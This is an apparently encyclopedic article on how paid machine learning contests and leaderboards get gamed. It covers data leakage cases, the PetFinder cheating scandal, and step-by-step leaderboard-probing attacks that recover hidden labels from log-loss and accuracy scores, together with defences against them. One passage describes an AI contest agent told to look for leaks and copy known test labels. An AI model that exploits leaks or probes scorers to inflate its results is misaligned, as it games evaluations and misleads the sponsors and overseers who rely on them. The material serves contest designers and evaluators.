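# Gaming of incentive-paid machine learning networks and competitions

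## How paying for a score invites gaming

Machine learning means building programs, called models, that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Much of the work behind them comes from strangers who are rewarded for results. Companies offer prizes for the best sales forecast. Labelling platforms pay people a few cents at a time to label images and text. Public leaderboards rank chatbots, and some networks pay crypto tokens to whoever supplies useful predictions or computation. In each case, a participant (a person, a team or an automated agent) gains by raising a number that is only a proxy for what the buyer wants. Gaming means raising that number without improving the underlying work, whether or not a rule forbids it.

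### Sponsor, evaluator and payment rule

A sponsor wants a quality that is hard to observe directly, such as careful labels or a forecast that will still be accurate next month. An evaluator turns each participant's work into a score. The evaluator may be a formula that compares predictions with secret answers, a human reviewer, a crowd of voters, another model or, on some token networks, a fellow participant paid to grade. A payment rule then converts the score into money, tokens, rank or publicity.

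Kaggle, the best-known host of such contests, started in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2017. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), written from inside the company, defines an AI competition as a task with an objective scoring function that independent teams attempt in parallel before a deadline. Prizes run from thousands to millions of dollars, according to *How to Host a Data Competition* (Anderson-Cook, Myers and colleagues, 2019), though Sculley and colleagues think recognition from sharing good ideas often motivates competitors more than prizes do.

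Leaderboards for commercial models usually pay no cash, but companies can still profit from a high rank. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that rank is associated with commercial adoption, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as a marketing tool. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) concludes that companies have strong reasons to manipulate the rankings in which their models appear.

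What makes all these arrangements fragile is that the sponsor sees the score but not the effort that produced it. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, put this into a small model. A contestant's average performance is

μ = ν(a, θ) + ξ(b; γ)

Here *a* is creative effort, which yields more when the contestant has more expertise, θ. The other input, *b*, is mechanistic effort, meaning rule-bound work such as trying thousands of settings, which needs no expertise and yields more as AI capability, γ, grows. The sponsor wants *a* but can only reward performance. Qiu and colleagues then had a language model count the techniques of each kind in nearly 1,500 Kaggle scripts, all from contests before ChatGPT. In their regressions, stronger contestants put in roughly 50% more creative effort than weaker ones, while mechanistic effort did not differ measurably. Mechanistic effort is not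 the same as gaming, since patient tuning can make a model better, but a sponsor who cannot distinguish the two kinds of effort also cannot distinguish them from the use of a stolen answer key.

### Training data, test data and the answer key

In a typical contest, the sponsor gives participants a training set of examples with answers, from which their models learn, and a test set of questions without answers. The evaluator compares the participants' predictions for the test set with an answer key that it keeps secret. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. A program can score perfectly on its training examples by storing them, but that doesn't help it make predictions about new patients or customers. A high score on unseen questions is evidence that the model has learned something general.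 If a participant has the answer key, a high score is no longer evidence of this, because the participant could have submitted the key itself.

Participants also want feedback while they work, and every score they receive reveals a little about the answer key. Kaggle addressed this by dividing the test set into a public part and a private part. Scores on the public part determine the live leaderboard during the contest, while scores on the private part, which participants see only after the close, determine the winners. Participants are not told which questions belong to which part. The proportions vary. *How Public and Private test set was split* (Brainiac, 2025), a forum post about a contest on the platform Zindi, quotes rules that make about 30% of the test data public and 70% private.

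Most hosts also cap the number of submissions, but the caps can be high. In a radiation-detection contest that Anderson-Cook and colleagues analysed, sixteen teams from US government laboratories made nearly 1,000 submissions in four months, and each of the top four teams made between 100 and 250.

A private test set becomes less reliable if the sponsor keeps using it. By 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores against the same 100 private tasks, which *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites as a slow leak. For stricter protection, Kaggle can ask participants for their code and run it on a machine with no network connection, so that the test questions are never sent out. A sponsor can also ask questions that nobody can answer yet. In a 2023 contest that Sculley and colleagues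 describe, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before any laboratory had determined them, so there was no answer key to steal. The organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published results.

### Cheating, exploitation and overfitting

Suppose a hospital offers a prize for predicting which patients will miss their appointments, and the rules allow one account per person and five submissions a day. A participant who opens six accounts to check the public score thirty times a day is cheating. Another participant notices that the hospital sorted its file before numbering the rows, so that low row numbers mostly belong to patients who turned up. Using row numbers in the model is permitted exploitation, because no rule forbids it, but they won't help in the clinic, where the hospital can't sort patients by whether they will turn up. A third participant tries 200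 versions of an honest model and keeps the one that does best on the public leaderboard. Part of that version's lead is luck with those particular patients, and it disappears on new ones. This is overfitting, and it may surprise both her and the hospital.

A contest's rules determine whether a tactic counts as cheating or exploitation. Zindi (2020) bans multiple accounts and private code sharing, and a HeroX listing shows the same two bans for a Kaggle contest sponsored by the trading firm Optiver. A sponsor can turn exploitation into cheating by adding a rule, without changing the value of any entry. Penalties don't address overfitting, because it happens without anyone breaking a rule.

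Real cases can be harder to classify. In the M5 Forecasting contest, teams predicted 28 days of sales at the retailer Walmart, and many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by "magic" factors of about 1.02 to 1.05 because this improved the public score. They did this deliberately and within the rules, and they had a reason to, since sales had risen every June for years. This looks like overfitting by people who partly believed in their adjustment. The trend broke in June 2016, the period used for final scoring. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) reports that some teams in the public top 100 fell sharply, while others that had not used the multipliers climbed by 1,000 to 5,000 places.

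### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a regularity seen in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. In the popular version, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens, building on Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*:

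- Regressional: whoever picks the highest score also picks the luckiest error, so the winner's true quality tends to fall short of the score.
- Extremal: a score that tracks quality over the ordinary range may lose touch with it at extreme values that nobody had seen before.
- Causal: if quality produces the score, or some common cause produces both, then pushing up the score by another path leaves quality where it was.
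- Adversarial: somebody with different aims learns which measure counts and arranges for high values of it to serve those aims.

The regressional effect occurs even when no participant misbehaves. Suppose the score is true quality plus random noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An entry that scores 10 points above average is then, on average, only 5 points better in true quality. *Goodhart Taxonomy* proposes using two measures with independent errors, one to choose the entry and the other to estimate its quality. A private test set roughly provides the second measure, but because it also picks the winner, the winning score still partly reflects luck.

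The adversarial variant matters most when a score is paid for. Manheim and Garrabrant call its incentive-driven form a cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In their model, the reward makes the participant care about the metric. The participant then changes some other cause of the metric that the sponsor had overlooked or assumed was constant, such as the row numbers in the hospital file. The adversarial variant therefore usually works through one of the others. A paid participant looks for causal shortcuts and for unusual extreme cases where the score misleads, and thousands of participants search more cases than any sponsor can check in advance. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" may be too broad a class to be of much use. The objection has some force for paid contests, because a designer who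 hears that a case is adversarial learns that somebody is manipulating the score but not which weakness they are exploiting.

### Routes to an unearned score

In practice the pushing happens in a fairly small number of places.

- Participants find the answers. The key may sit in a public database or in the timestamps of the files, and the rest is a matter of making it look like a model's predictions. Kaggle disqualified the winners of its PetFinder contest, on how quickly pets find homes, over a trick of this sort.
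- They infer the answers from the scores. Change one prediction, resubmit, and see whether the score moves. This is leaderboard probing.
- They report only the best of many tries. A developer who tests twenty variants of a model in private and publishes the top scorer has published some luck along with it.
- They copy others. Where graders earn by agreeing with one another, the cheapest method is to wait for somebody else's grades and repeat them.
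- They run several accounts, known as Sybil accounts, and so collect extra submissions, extra votes or extra shares of a reward.
- They substitute a machine for a person. A worker whom a platform pays for human judgement pastes the task into a chatbot.
- They exploit the metric itself. If an automatic grader gives higher marks to longer essays, participants write longer essays. Anderson-Cook and colleagues note that a host has to fix the metric before the contest opens, so that nothing learned from watching the entries can go into it.

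Several of these routes work well together. A participant with six accounts can probe six times as fast, and one with a copied solution can enter it under a second name. A sealed answer key helps against the first route but not against the chatbot.

### When gaming pays

Whether a participant takes one of these routes depends, at least for somebody who cares only about the money, on a comparison. Gaming pays when

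expected reward from gaming − cost of gaming − (chance of detection × penalty) > expected reward from honest work − cost of honest work

In a hypothetical contest with a single $10,000 prize, an honest entry costs $2,000 in time and computing and has a 25% chance of winning, so its average value is 0.25 × 10,000 − 2,000 = $500. A participant who has come across the answers spends $300 disguising them and would have an 80% chance of winning if nobody checked. The organisers catch 30% of such entries, and those caught receive no prize and lose, say, $1,000 in future winnings. The average value of gaming is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 × 10,000 − 300 − 0.3 × 1,000 = $5,000, ten times that of an honest entry.

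The sponsor could close that gap by changing any one of three things while keeping the others fixed. It could catch 80% of such entries, or set the penalty at $16,000, which is more than the prize. It could also improve the evaluator until the gamed entry wins less than about 16% of the time, for instance by scoring on fresh data where the stolen answers are useless. Only improving the evaluator works against permitted exploitation, because there is no offence to detect or punish.

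Platforms can't easily impose large penalties on strangers. Zindi disqualifies first offenders and withholds prizes and points for six months, and it permanently bans anyone who offends again. Someone who can open a new account loses almost nothing from these penalties unless they have a reputation on the site. Zindi's code review is probably a stronger deterrent. The platform may ask the top 20 entrants to submit their code, usually within 48 hours, and it lowers an entry's rank to match the result its code reproduces. Random audits raise the chance of detection for less money than checking everyone, and requiring participants to put up a stake in advance gives the platform something it can confiscate if they cheat.

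A sponsor can also make gaming harder by changing how the leaderboard combines scores. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train a model on to move it into first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of 24 tasks with 4,507 ranked models, the median model needed 13 tasks if the leaderboard averaged the scores and 22 if it used the mean win rate, which measures how often a model beats its rivals. Training on more tasks costs more and is more likely to be noticed.

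Bigger prizes are a doubtful remedy for gaming. Qiu and colleagues find that concentrating rewards on the top performers encourages more creative effort, but in their model the contestants who over-invest in mechanistic work are the weaker ones, whereas a participant with the answer key expects to come first. Doubling the prize in the example above raises the payoff from honest work to $3,000 and the payoff from gaming to $10,600, which widens the gap between them from $4,500 to $7,600.

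Gaming also makes honest entry less profitable. The gamer in the example wins and keeps the prize 56% of the time. If an honest rival's one-in-four chance applies only to the remaining 44%, its overall chance of winning drops to 11%, and its average result falls from a $500 gain to a $900 loss. The rival would then do better to leave the contest or start looking for the answers too.

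## Answers leaked through Kaggle competition data

In early 2019 PetFinder.my, a Malaysian site that lists stray and shelter animals, ran a Kaggle contest to predict how quickly a pet would find a home based on its listing. The site hoped to learn what makes a listing appealing and to turn the best models into tools for shelters. PetFinder.my (2019) reported 2,000 teams and total prizes of 100,000 ringgit. BestPetting, a team of three, won the first prize of $10,000.

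The pets in the test set were real animals with public listings, so a participant who matched a test row to its listing could look up what had happened to the animal. According to the machine learning company DataRobot, the team BestPetting scraped these outcomes from PetFinder.my and encoded them in what looked like a random identifier for each row. VICE's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that, to hide the cheating, the team spread the decoding over layers of functions with dull names such as "get_dict" and "process". It also used the true answer for only about one pet in ten and submitted an ordinary model's predictions for the rest.

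That model was decent. Benjamin Minixhofer, a rival competitor, calculated that without the stolen answers the entry would have scored 0.4275 and come about 100th. Correcting a tenth of the predictions removes roughly a tenth of the error, which adds about 0.06 on a scale that ends at 1. The leading teams' scores were so close that this small gain was worth about a hundred places. VICE gives the winning score as 0.912, which is hard to believe if the team altered only one prediction in ten.

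Nobody could have caught this from the score alone. It was no higher than a very good team might reach, and one member of BestPetting, Pavel Pleskov, was a Grandmaster, Kaggle's top rank. Legitimate models also predict some pets correctly, so the altered rows didn't stand out. Comparing public and private scores wouldn't have helped either, because a team that can look up the answers for both sets does equally well on both.

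Minixhofer, who had finished sixth while still at school, found the trick while adapting the winning entry. PetFinder.my lists him among the volunteers who offered to build its AI tools. He had to work out what each piece of the code did, and nine months after the contest closed he came to the decoding functions. Kaggle disqualified BestPetting in January 2020 and permanently banned Pleskov, whom it believed to be the main culprit. Pleskov also lost his job at H2O.ai, a software company that promotes its Grandmasters on its website. In his apology he promised to return the prize money and wrote that he had wanted the ranking points, not the cash, so a smaller prize would probably not have stopped him. The risk to his career didn't either, presumably because he thought he was unlikely to be caught.

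### What counts as leakage

BestPetting sought out the answers, but in many other contests the organisers have given them away without noticing. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the thing to predict) that a modeller should not legitimately have. What is legitimate depends on what the model is for. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) describes a hypothetical model that predicts illness from the number of days a person has missed work. It would do well on old records, but a doctor couldn't use it to get a warning before the patient falls ill.

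Rosset and colleagues give an exact condition for avoiding leaks when predicting the future. If a model must predict, at time *t*, an outcome *y* that becomes known only at *t* + Δ*t*, every input *x* in the training data must have the value it had at time *t*, unaffected by later events. This is often hard to arrange because organisations overwrite their records. The researchers met the problem at IBM, where they predicted which companies would buy an IBM product from what was known at the end of 2006. Adding text from the companies' websites greatly improved the model. But they had only the current websites, where companies that had bought IBM's WebSphere software often mentioned it, so the text could reveal the purchases the model was meant to predict.

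According to the same paper, most leaks happen because organisers combine data from several sources or periods without hiding where each record came from, or because they accidentally create a new pattern while preparing the files.

### Patient numbers and deleted diagnoses

KDD Cup 2008, that year's edition of the oldest data mining contest, was about detecting breast cancer. Siemens Medical Solutions supplied data on 1,712 patients for training, 118 of whom had cancer. Its software had marked suspicious spots on their X-ray images and described each spot with 117 unexplained numbers. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, report what they found when they plotted the patients' ID numbers against the diagnoses:

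| Patient ID | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The pattern carried over to the test set. One of the two tasks was to list as many healthy patients as possible, and a single cancer patient on the list disqualified the entry. The team's models made their first mistake within about 200 patients without the ID numbers, and at around 1,100 with them. The team listed 1,020 patients and won by a wide margin. On the other task, ranking the suspicious spots, the ID raised the score in the team's own trials from 0.0834 to 0.0882, a gain about as large as the gap between its winning score of 0.0933 and the runner-up's 0.089. The organisers later explained that they had pooled data from different periods to get more cancer cases.

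Deleting the ID column would not have fixed the leak. The IBM team tried to predict each patient's ID group from the 117 numbers, using only the harmless spots. It measured success by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The AUC was 0.865 for the lowest ID group and 0.75 for the highest. Any reasonable model could therefore infer something about where a patient's record came from, and so how likely cancer was, without the ID. Perlich and colleagues conclude that every team's results were probably inflated.

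The same group won a second medical contest in 2008, organised by the operations research society INFORMS. The task was to find the hospital records of patients who had caught pneumonia. To hide the answers, the organisers deleted the pneumonia codes but changed nothing else. If pneumonia had been a patient's only diagnosis, the record still flagged a medical condition but listed none, and every such record in the test set was a positive. Rosset and colleagues estimate that this trace alone gave an AUC of 0.84, while the second-placed team's full model scored 0.83. Their own entry scored 0.88 with or without the variable they had built to exploit the leak, apparently because their software for constructing features had captured it anyway. A participant could therefore have won the contest through leakage without knowing it.

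### Finding a hidden social network

Data can still be identifiable after names are removed if its structure is distinctive. The IJCNN Social Network Challenge ran on Kaggle from November 2010 to January 2011 and attracted 119 teams. The organisers had copied part of a social network, replaced the users' names with random numbers and withheld some of the links. Participants received about 7.2 million links among 1.1 million accounts, plus 8,960 more pairs of accounts, and had to work out which half of those pairs were real links and which half were fake.

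During the contest, somebody revealed on the forum that the network was the photo-sharing site Flickr. Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011), in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*, describe how they used this to win. They downloaded the links of about two million Flickr accounts and began with the most popular accounts, which were nearly the same in the contest data and their own copy (27 of the top 30 matched). They identified ten of these by eye, by comparing how much the followers of each pair of popular accounts overlapped. A program then extended the matching to other accounts. If several neighbours of an unknown account already had a match, it looked for the Flickr account with the most similar set of neighbours.

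This took a few hours on an ordinary laptop. The team identified both accounts in 64.7% of the test pairs, with 95.2% accuracy, and for those it could look up whether the link existed on Flickr. Where an account had several possible matches, the team accepted a result only if all the matches gave the same answer. For the remaining quarter of the pairs, it used a machine learning model trained on test answers it had already recovered. The combined entry had an AUC of 0.981. The second-place team, which included Will Cukierski, later of Kaggle, reached 0.969 by ordinary prediction.

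Once they had a clear lead, Narayanan and colleagues told the organisers what they were doing and offered to withdraw. The organisers accepted the method, noted that it was new, and let the team win.

### Timestamps, rounding and row order

Sculley and colleagues surveyed more than a decade of Kaggle contests and found leaks in details that people don't usually think of as data, such as file timestamps. In SETI Breakthrough Listen, a contest on detecting alien signals, the organisers processed the files one class at a time and didn't reset the timestamps, so participants could separate signals from noise by file date. The organisers had added artificial "alien" signals to real telescope recordings, taking care to match the averages and spreads. But the code that added the signals stored numbers at 16-bit precision, while the original recordings used 32-bit, and the tiny difference in rounding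 was enough to tell the two classes apart.

Shuffling data can cause leaks as well as prevent them. In a 2023 contest on predicting how fast AI models run, the organisers shuffled two of the five subsets with the same random seed, and teams improved their scores by applying the order of one subset to the other. In a contest on laboratory earthquakes, the leak came from a research paper. A few teams found the paper, which described the test data and included a graph of it.

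Guts (2018), in *Target Leakage in ML*, draws a similar lesson from the 2018 Santander Value Prediction contest, for which the bank had given its data columns meaningless names. Competitors worked out that the columns formed a time series, which showed them how the columns related to the value they had to predict. In a 2019 energy contest, entrants found that some of the meter readings they were supposed to predict were publicly available. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020) reports that 3,614 teams made 39,403 submissions, so the leak complicated the work of many honest entrants.

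Organisers still make these old mistakes. In June 2026 Zindi opened a contest on identifying fish ponds from satellite data, with a prize of 1,000 Swiss francs. BigZ (2026), in *Critical Data Leakage*, reported a perfect score of 1.0 that required no model. The training file listed 570 rows labelled 0, followed by 393 labelled 1. To check whether the test file had the same order, BigZ correlated each feature with the label in the training file and with the row number in the test file. The two sets of correlations correlated with each other at 0.911. A participant could therefore answer 0 for the first 515 test rows and 1 for the rest.

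Another participant reproduced the finding, and several asked Zindi to shuffle the test rows and rescore the entries. Shuffling wouldn't have been enough, because anyone who had kept the original file could match its rows to the shuffled ones by their features and copy the labels. The organisers would have needed test data from ponds that nobody had seen. One commenter was reassured by the code review at the end of the contest, where an entry consisting of row numbers would look like cheating. The review would probably catch any winner who had done this, but until then honest participants can't tell from the leaderboard how well they are doing.

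In late 2020, users noticed that Kaggle's website was sending their private scores and ranks to their browsers during a contest. A participant could use these to tune a model to the private test set as if it were the public one. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) calls leakage through returned scores "dynamic" and leakage contained in the files "static". Security Report's *Kaggle fixes vulnerability that disclosed private leaderboard data via API* quotes Kaggle's finding that the bug might have existed since 18 November 2019. Kaggle fixed it quickly, identified one person who it believed had profited in a past contest, and expected most results to stand.

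### Is exploiting a leak a skill?

Perlich and colleagues defend their use of the patient numbers. They regard the discovery of leaks as an "integral and important part of successful data analysis", and complain that their field has neglected looking at data with an open mind before modelling it. Their argument is a serious one, because a company that hires an analyst wants someone who notices when a model is accurate for the wrong reason, and most participants in the KDD Cup evidently didn't notice. Public contests also expose leaks faster than private projects do, because thousands of teams are looking. Sculley and colleagues count this among the advantages of such contests.

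The case against exploiting leaks is that the sponsor ends up with nothing it can use. Massaron and Banachewicz (2022) point out in *The Kaggle Book* that a leak helps a participant rank highly but makes the solution "unusable or at best suboptimal" for the company that paid for it. Perlich and colleagues agree that the ID pattern was worthless in practice, and Narayanan and colleagues say that de-anonymisation undermines the purpose of a contest. The two sides disagree less about leaks than about what a prize is for. Finding a leak takes skill, but using it to raise a score is still gaming, and a contest that pays only for the score rewards that gaming whether or not the participant discloses the leak.

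Reporting a leak matters because the organisers can then decide what to do about it. *Data Leak* (2020) was written by an entrant in a 2020 Zindi contest on recognising birds by their calls. He believed a leak had given him 909 of 911 correct answers, and asked Zindi to remove his entry before the contest closed. He also asked which submissions the organisers should now reject. That is hard to answer because some participants will have used the leak on purpose, others will have used it a little, and in a contest like the pneumonia one, some won't know they used it.

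It can also be hard to say whether a pattern is a leak. Rosset and colleagues point out that the patient ID might have been legitimate if the groups had stood for regions with different cancer rates, since a doctor would know the region too. Organisers can settle such questions with a rule. In April 2026 Zindi found that participants in an environmental contest could raise their scores considerably by combining latitude and longitude with outside records of occurrences. Zindi's staff reminded participants in a notice, *Action Required* (meganomaly, 2026), that they could use only the supplied datasets and no coordinates. The organisers wanted models based on climate, even though geography may well help to predict what occurs where.

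### Checking the data before release

The easiest defence is to look for leaks before participants do. Guts suggests asking of every column whether it will be available when the model makes a prediction, and what values it could have by then. Rosset and colleagues add that organisers should be suspicious of results that are too good. In the pneumonia contest, someone should have investigated why a small change in how the model treated the number of diagnoses raised the AUC from 0.80 to 0.88.

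Organisers can automate some checks for leaks. *tsdataleaks* (2024) describes a program that searches a forecasting contest's training data for stretches of the test period. Such overlaps can arise when organisers build new series by joining randomly chosen blocks of old ones. An organiser could also train a model on only row numbers, IDs, file sizes and timestamps. If the model beats guessing, there is probably a leak. This test would have caught the leaks involving the fish ponds, the patient numbers and the SETI timestamps, but not the rounding error or the Flickr match, because an audit finds only the kinds of leak that the auditor thought of.

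Participants can run the same audit to exploit leaks. *Spatial Atlas* (2026) describes an AI agent that enters machine learning competitions and is instructed to check for leaks before it trains anything. It compares IDs, looks for duplicate rows, examines the order of timestamps and searches for identical files. If more than half of the test rows also appear in the training set, the agent is instructed to copy the known labels. Nobody has measured how often it finds a leak, but the checks take little effort, so organisers should expect future entrants to run them.

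### Keeping the test set out of reach

Keeping the test answers secret is only a partial defence. As *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) explains, participants still have the test questions and can use them when preparing their data, for example by scaling each column using its average across the combined training and test sets. Competitors often did this in the two Kaggle contests the paper examined. The benefit is usually modest, but in real use the future cases would not be available to include in the average.

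In a code contest, Kaggle runs each participant's program offline, so nobody can match the test rows to Flickr accounts or sort them by hand, but the program still has access to them. If the ID numbers had the same pattern in training and test data, a program in the KDD Cup could have used it as easily as the IBM team did. A determined cheat could also include a copy of a whole public website in the submission and have the program look up each test case there. Code contests therefore work best when the answers are not already on the internet.

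Organisers can make sure of that by collecting the test data after the deadline. The protein contest did this by taking its answers from later laboratory work, and Sculley and colleagues describe other versions. The Konwinski Prize organisers freeze the submitted models for three months, then test them on software problems that programmers reported during that time. A contest on predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer used conversations from after the deadline for its final test. The AI Mathematical Olympiad commissioned new problems from an international team of mathematicians, since the models that participants use may have been trained on existing ones.

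In 2025 Sculley and colleagues reported that every major language model they had tested contained detailed information from standard Kaggle test sets. They recommend treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. They accept that this prevents other researchers from repeating exactly the same test.

Scoring entries on data collected after the deadline would have defeated BestPetting, whose stored answers were useless for pets that hadn't yet appeared on the site. This method protects less against leaks that the organisers create themselves. If a hospital group collected data on new patients after the deadline but again combined two clinics with different cancer rates and separate ranges of ID numbers, the ID would still predict the diagnosis. Sponsors also have to wait for their results, and some have no supply of new cases.

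### Reading the winners' code

Many hosts inspect the winning teams' code before paying them. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, required source code and a written description so that the organisers could check that the method could plausibly have produced the predictions. Narayanan and colleagues describe how to get past such a check. A team that relied on stolen answers alone would be caught, but one already near the top could close a small gap by training its ordinary model on them. Winning entries combine many models with a huge number of parameters, and a reviewer could hardly tell that some came from the test set. To find out, the organisers would have to retrain the model from the official data or test it on new cases.

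BestPetting used a cruder method, with a decoding routine that a patient reader could find, but finding it still took nine months. Minixhofer thinks winners should have to publish their code. Kaggle's rules at the time required an open-source licence, which many hosts took to mean publication, but a team could comply by showing the code only to the host. If the code were published, the losing teams could read it, and they know the problem well and have good reason to read closely.

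Closer inspection also leads to more disputes. The forum post *Kaggle DFDC Failure* complains that Kaggle disqualified the top entry on the private leaderboard of its $1 million deepfake detection contest under ambiguous rules that no reasonable person could have followed. It advises others to think twice about how much effort they put into these platforms.

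## What leaderboard scores give away, and how much competitors overfit

A leaderboard can reveal the hidden labels even when the host's data files contain no leaks. The evaluator calculates each score from those labels, so a participant who chooses her predictions carefully can sometimes work backwards from the score to the labels. The speed of this leaderboard probing depends on the metric, and it is very fast with log-loss, a common one.

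### Reading labels from a log-loss score

Log-loss scores predictions given as probabilities. For each test case, the evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the participant gave to the correct answer. A probability of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.36, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The score is the average loss over the test set, so lower is better.

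Suppose a contest scored by average log loss has 512 test images, each belonging to class A, B or C. A participant who assigns each class a probability of one third gets a loss of ln 3, about 1.0986, on that image whichever class is correct. She does this for 511 images and submits 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C on the last one, so her score depends only on that image's class. The leaderboard will show 1.0972 if it belongs to A, 1.0996 if it belongs to B and 1.1010 if it belongs to C, so she learns the label from a single submission.

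Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, explains how to get several labels from one submission. His smallest example has two images and three classes. The participant gives the first image probabilities of e⁻² for A, e⁻¹ for B and the remainder for C, and gives the second image e⁻⁸, e⁻⁴ and the remainder. There are nine possible pairs of labels, and each produces a different average cost:

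| | Second is A (cost 8) | Second is B (cost 4) | Second is C (cost 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First is A (cost 2) | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| First is B (cost 1) | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| First is C (cost 0.70) | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

A score of 3.00 therefore means that the first image is A and the second is B.

In a larger test set, the participant first subtracts the costs she already knows. Suppose she has worked out *k* of the *n* labels, is probing a batch of *m* more, and gives all *c* classes equal probability on the rest. The known labels cost almost nothing, so

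total cost of the batch = n × score − (n − k − m) × ln c

The competitor calculates the loss for the batch under each of the cᵐ possible sets of labels, keeps the set that matches the reported score, and moves on to the next batch.

The batches have to be small because the number of possible label sets grows quickly, from 729 for six images with three classes to 59,049 for ten. Each set needs a distinguishable log loss, but the range of losses is limited because hosts usually don't accept probabilities below about 10⁻¹⁵. Whitehill found predictions for six images that kept the average losses of any two sets at least 0.0015 apart. When a leaderboard score covers 512 images and is rounded to five decimals, as Kaggle's was, the rounding changes the average loss calculated for six of them by at most about 0.0004, so he could always tell the sets apart. For seven images, he never found predictions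 that kept all the sets more than 0.0001 apart.

Whitehill tried the method in 2017 on the Intel & MobileODT contest, where participants had to sort cervical scans into three categories to help choose a treatment. Kaggle allowed five submissions a day and, in the first stage, scored each one on all 512 test images. After 98 rounds, without training a model or downloading the images, he had every label and a perfect log-loss of 0.00000. He ranked fourth of 848 because several others had the same score, whether or not they got it legitimately.

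The first stage was mainly for feedback and carried no prize. For the second stage, Kaggle enlarged the test set but kept the same 512 images as the basis of the public leaderboard, so Whitehill still appeared to have a perfect score. The final ranking, which decided the $100,000 in prize money, used the whole enlarged set. Whitehill had answered "one third each" for the new images, which made up three quarters of that set, and he fell to 225th. He still finished ahead of more than 600 contestants, entirely because the old images counted toward the final score. Whitehill recommends that hosts decide the result only on test cases that have never contributed to a returned score.

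Scoring only a hidden subset of cases slows the attack but doesn't stop it. The participant changes one prediction at a time until the score moves, which identifies a scored case. She can then estimate how many cases are scored from the size of the change. In simulations with 2,048 cases, 512 of them scored, Whitehill recovered 93.6% of the scored labels when the leaderboard showed five decimals. He recovered 59.4% with three decimals and 38.8% with one, not much above the 33.3% expected from guessing. But showing only one decimal also hides most honest improvements. After the preliminary steps, the attack took 512 rounds, which would take more than three months at five submissions a day.

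### A majority vote of random guesses

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is harder to exploit because it doesn't show which answers were correct. A participant can change one answer and see whether the score moves, but this yields at most one label per submission. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a more efficient attack for questions with two possible answers:

1. Submit many lists of answers, each chosen by coin flips.
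2. If a list scores below 50%, flip all its answers, which turns 49% into 51%. (Blum and Hardt simply discard such lists, but flipping them makes use of every submission.)
3. For each question, take the majority vote of the lists.

Each list's votes are now slightly more likely to match the answer key than not, and the majority vote combines these small advantages.

Suppose a competitor submits 400 random lists of answers to a public test set of 4,000 binary labels. The number of correct answers in a list varies around 2,000 with a standard deviation of √4,000 / 2, or about 32. The average distance from 2,000 is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 25 answers, so after flipping every list with fewer than 2,000 correct, a typical list has 2,025 correct answers, or 50.63%. On any one question, about 202.5 of the 400 votes will be correct on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority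 is correct if more than 200 votes are. Under a normal approximation, the chance of that is Φ(2.5 / 10), or about 60%, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve below *z* standard deviations above its mean.

The final entry therefore scores about 60% on the public leaderboard, although no one has read a question. It scores 50% on fresh data because the votes contain no information about other labels. Discarding the low-scoring lists instead of flipping them gives about 57%. Changing one answer at a time would give 55% after 400 submissions, and less if the participant didn't know which questions counted. The random lists work without that knowledge. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the 4,000 scored labels were hidden among 12,000, and the final entry remained at chance level on the other 8,000.

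With *k* submissions and *n* labels, the same calculation gives an expected score of Φ(√(2k / πn)), so four times as many submissions roughly double the lead over chance. The table compares the vote with simply keeping the best of 400 random lists:

| Labels in the public test set | Lead of the best single list | Lead of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7 points | 19 points |
| 4,000 | 2.3 points | 10 points |
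| 10,000 | 1.5 points | 6 points |
| 100,000 | 0.5 points | 2 points |

An honest participant can do something similar by accident. If she tries hundreds of models and averages the twenty with the best public scores, she is taking a vote among models she selected partly for their luck. Luck adds much less to her score than it does with coin flips, because her models mostly agree with one another and are usually right for good reasons.

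Rounding the scores is a weak defence against the voting attack. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works as long as the returned scores are accurate to about 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. For 4,000 labels, that is 1.6 percentage points. Kaggle's scores were more than a thousand times as precise as that.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to return a new score only when it is clearly better than the old one. They call it the Ladder mechanism. In its basic form it works on losses such as the share of wrong answers, where lower is better:

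1. The host chooses a margin, η. The team starts with no recorded best.
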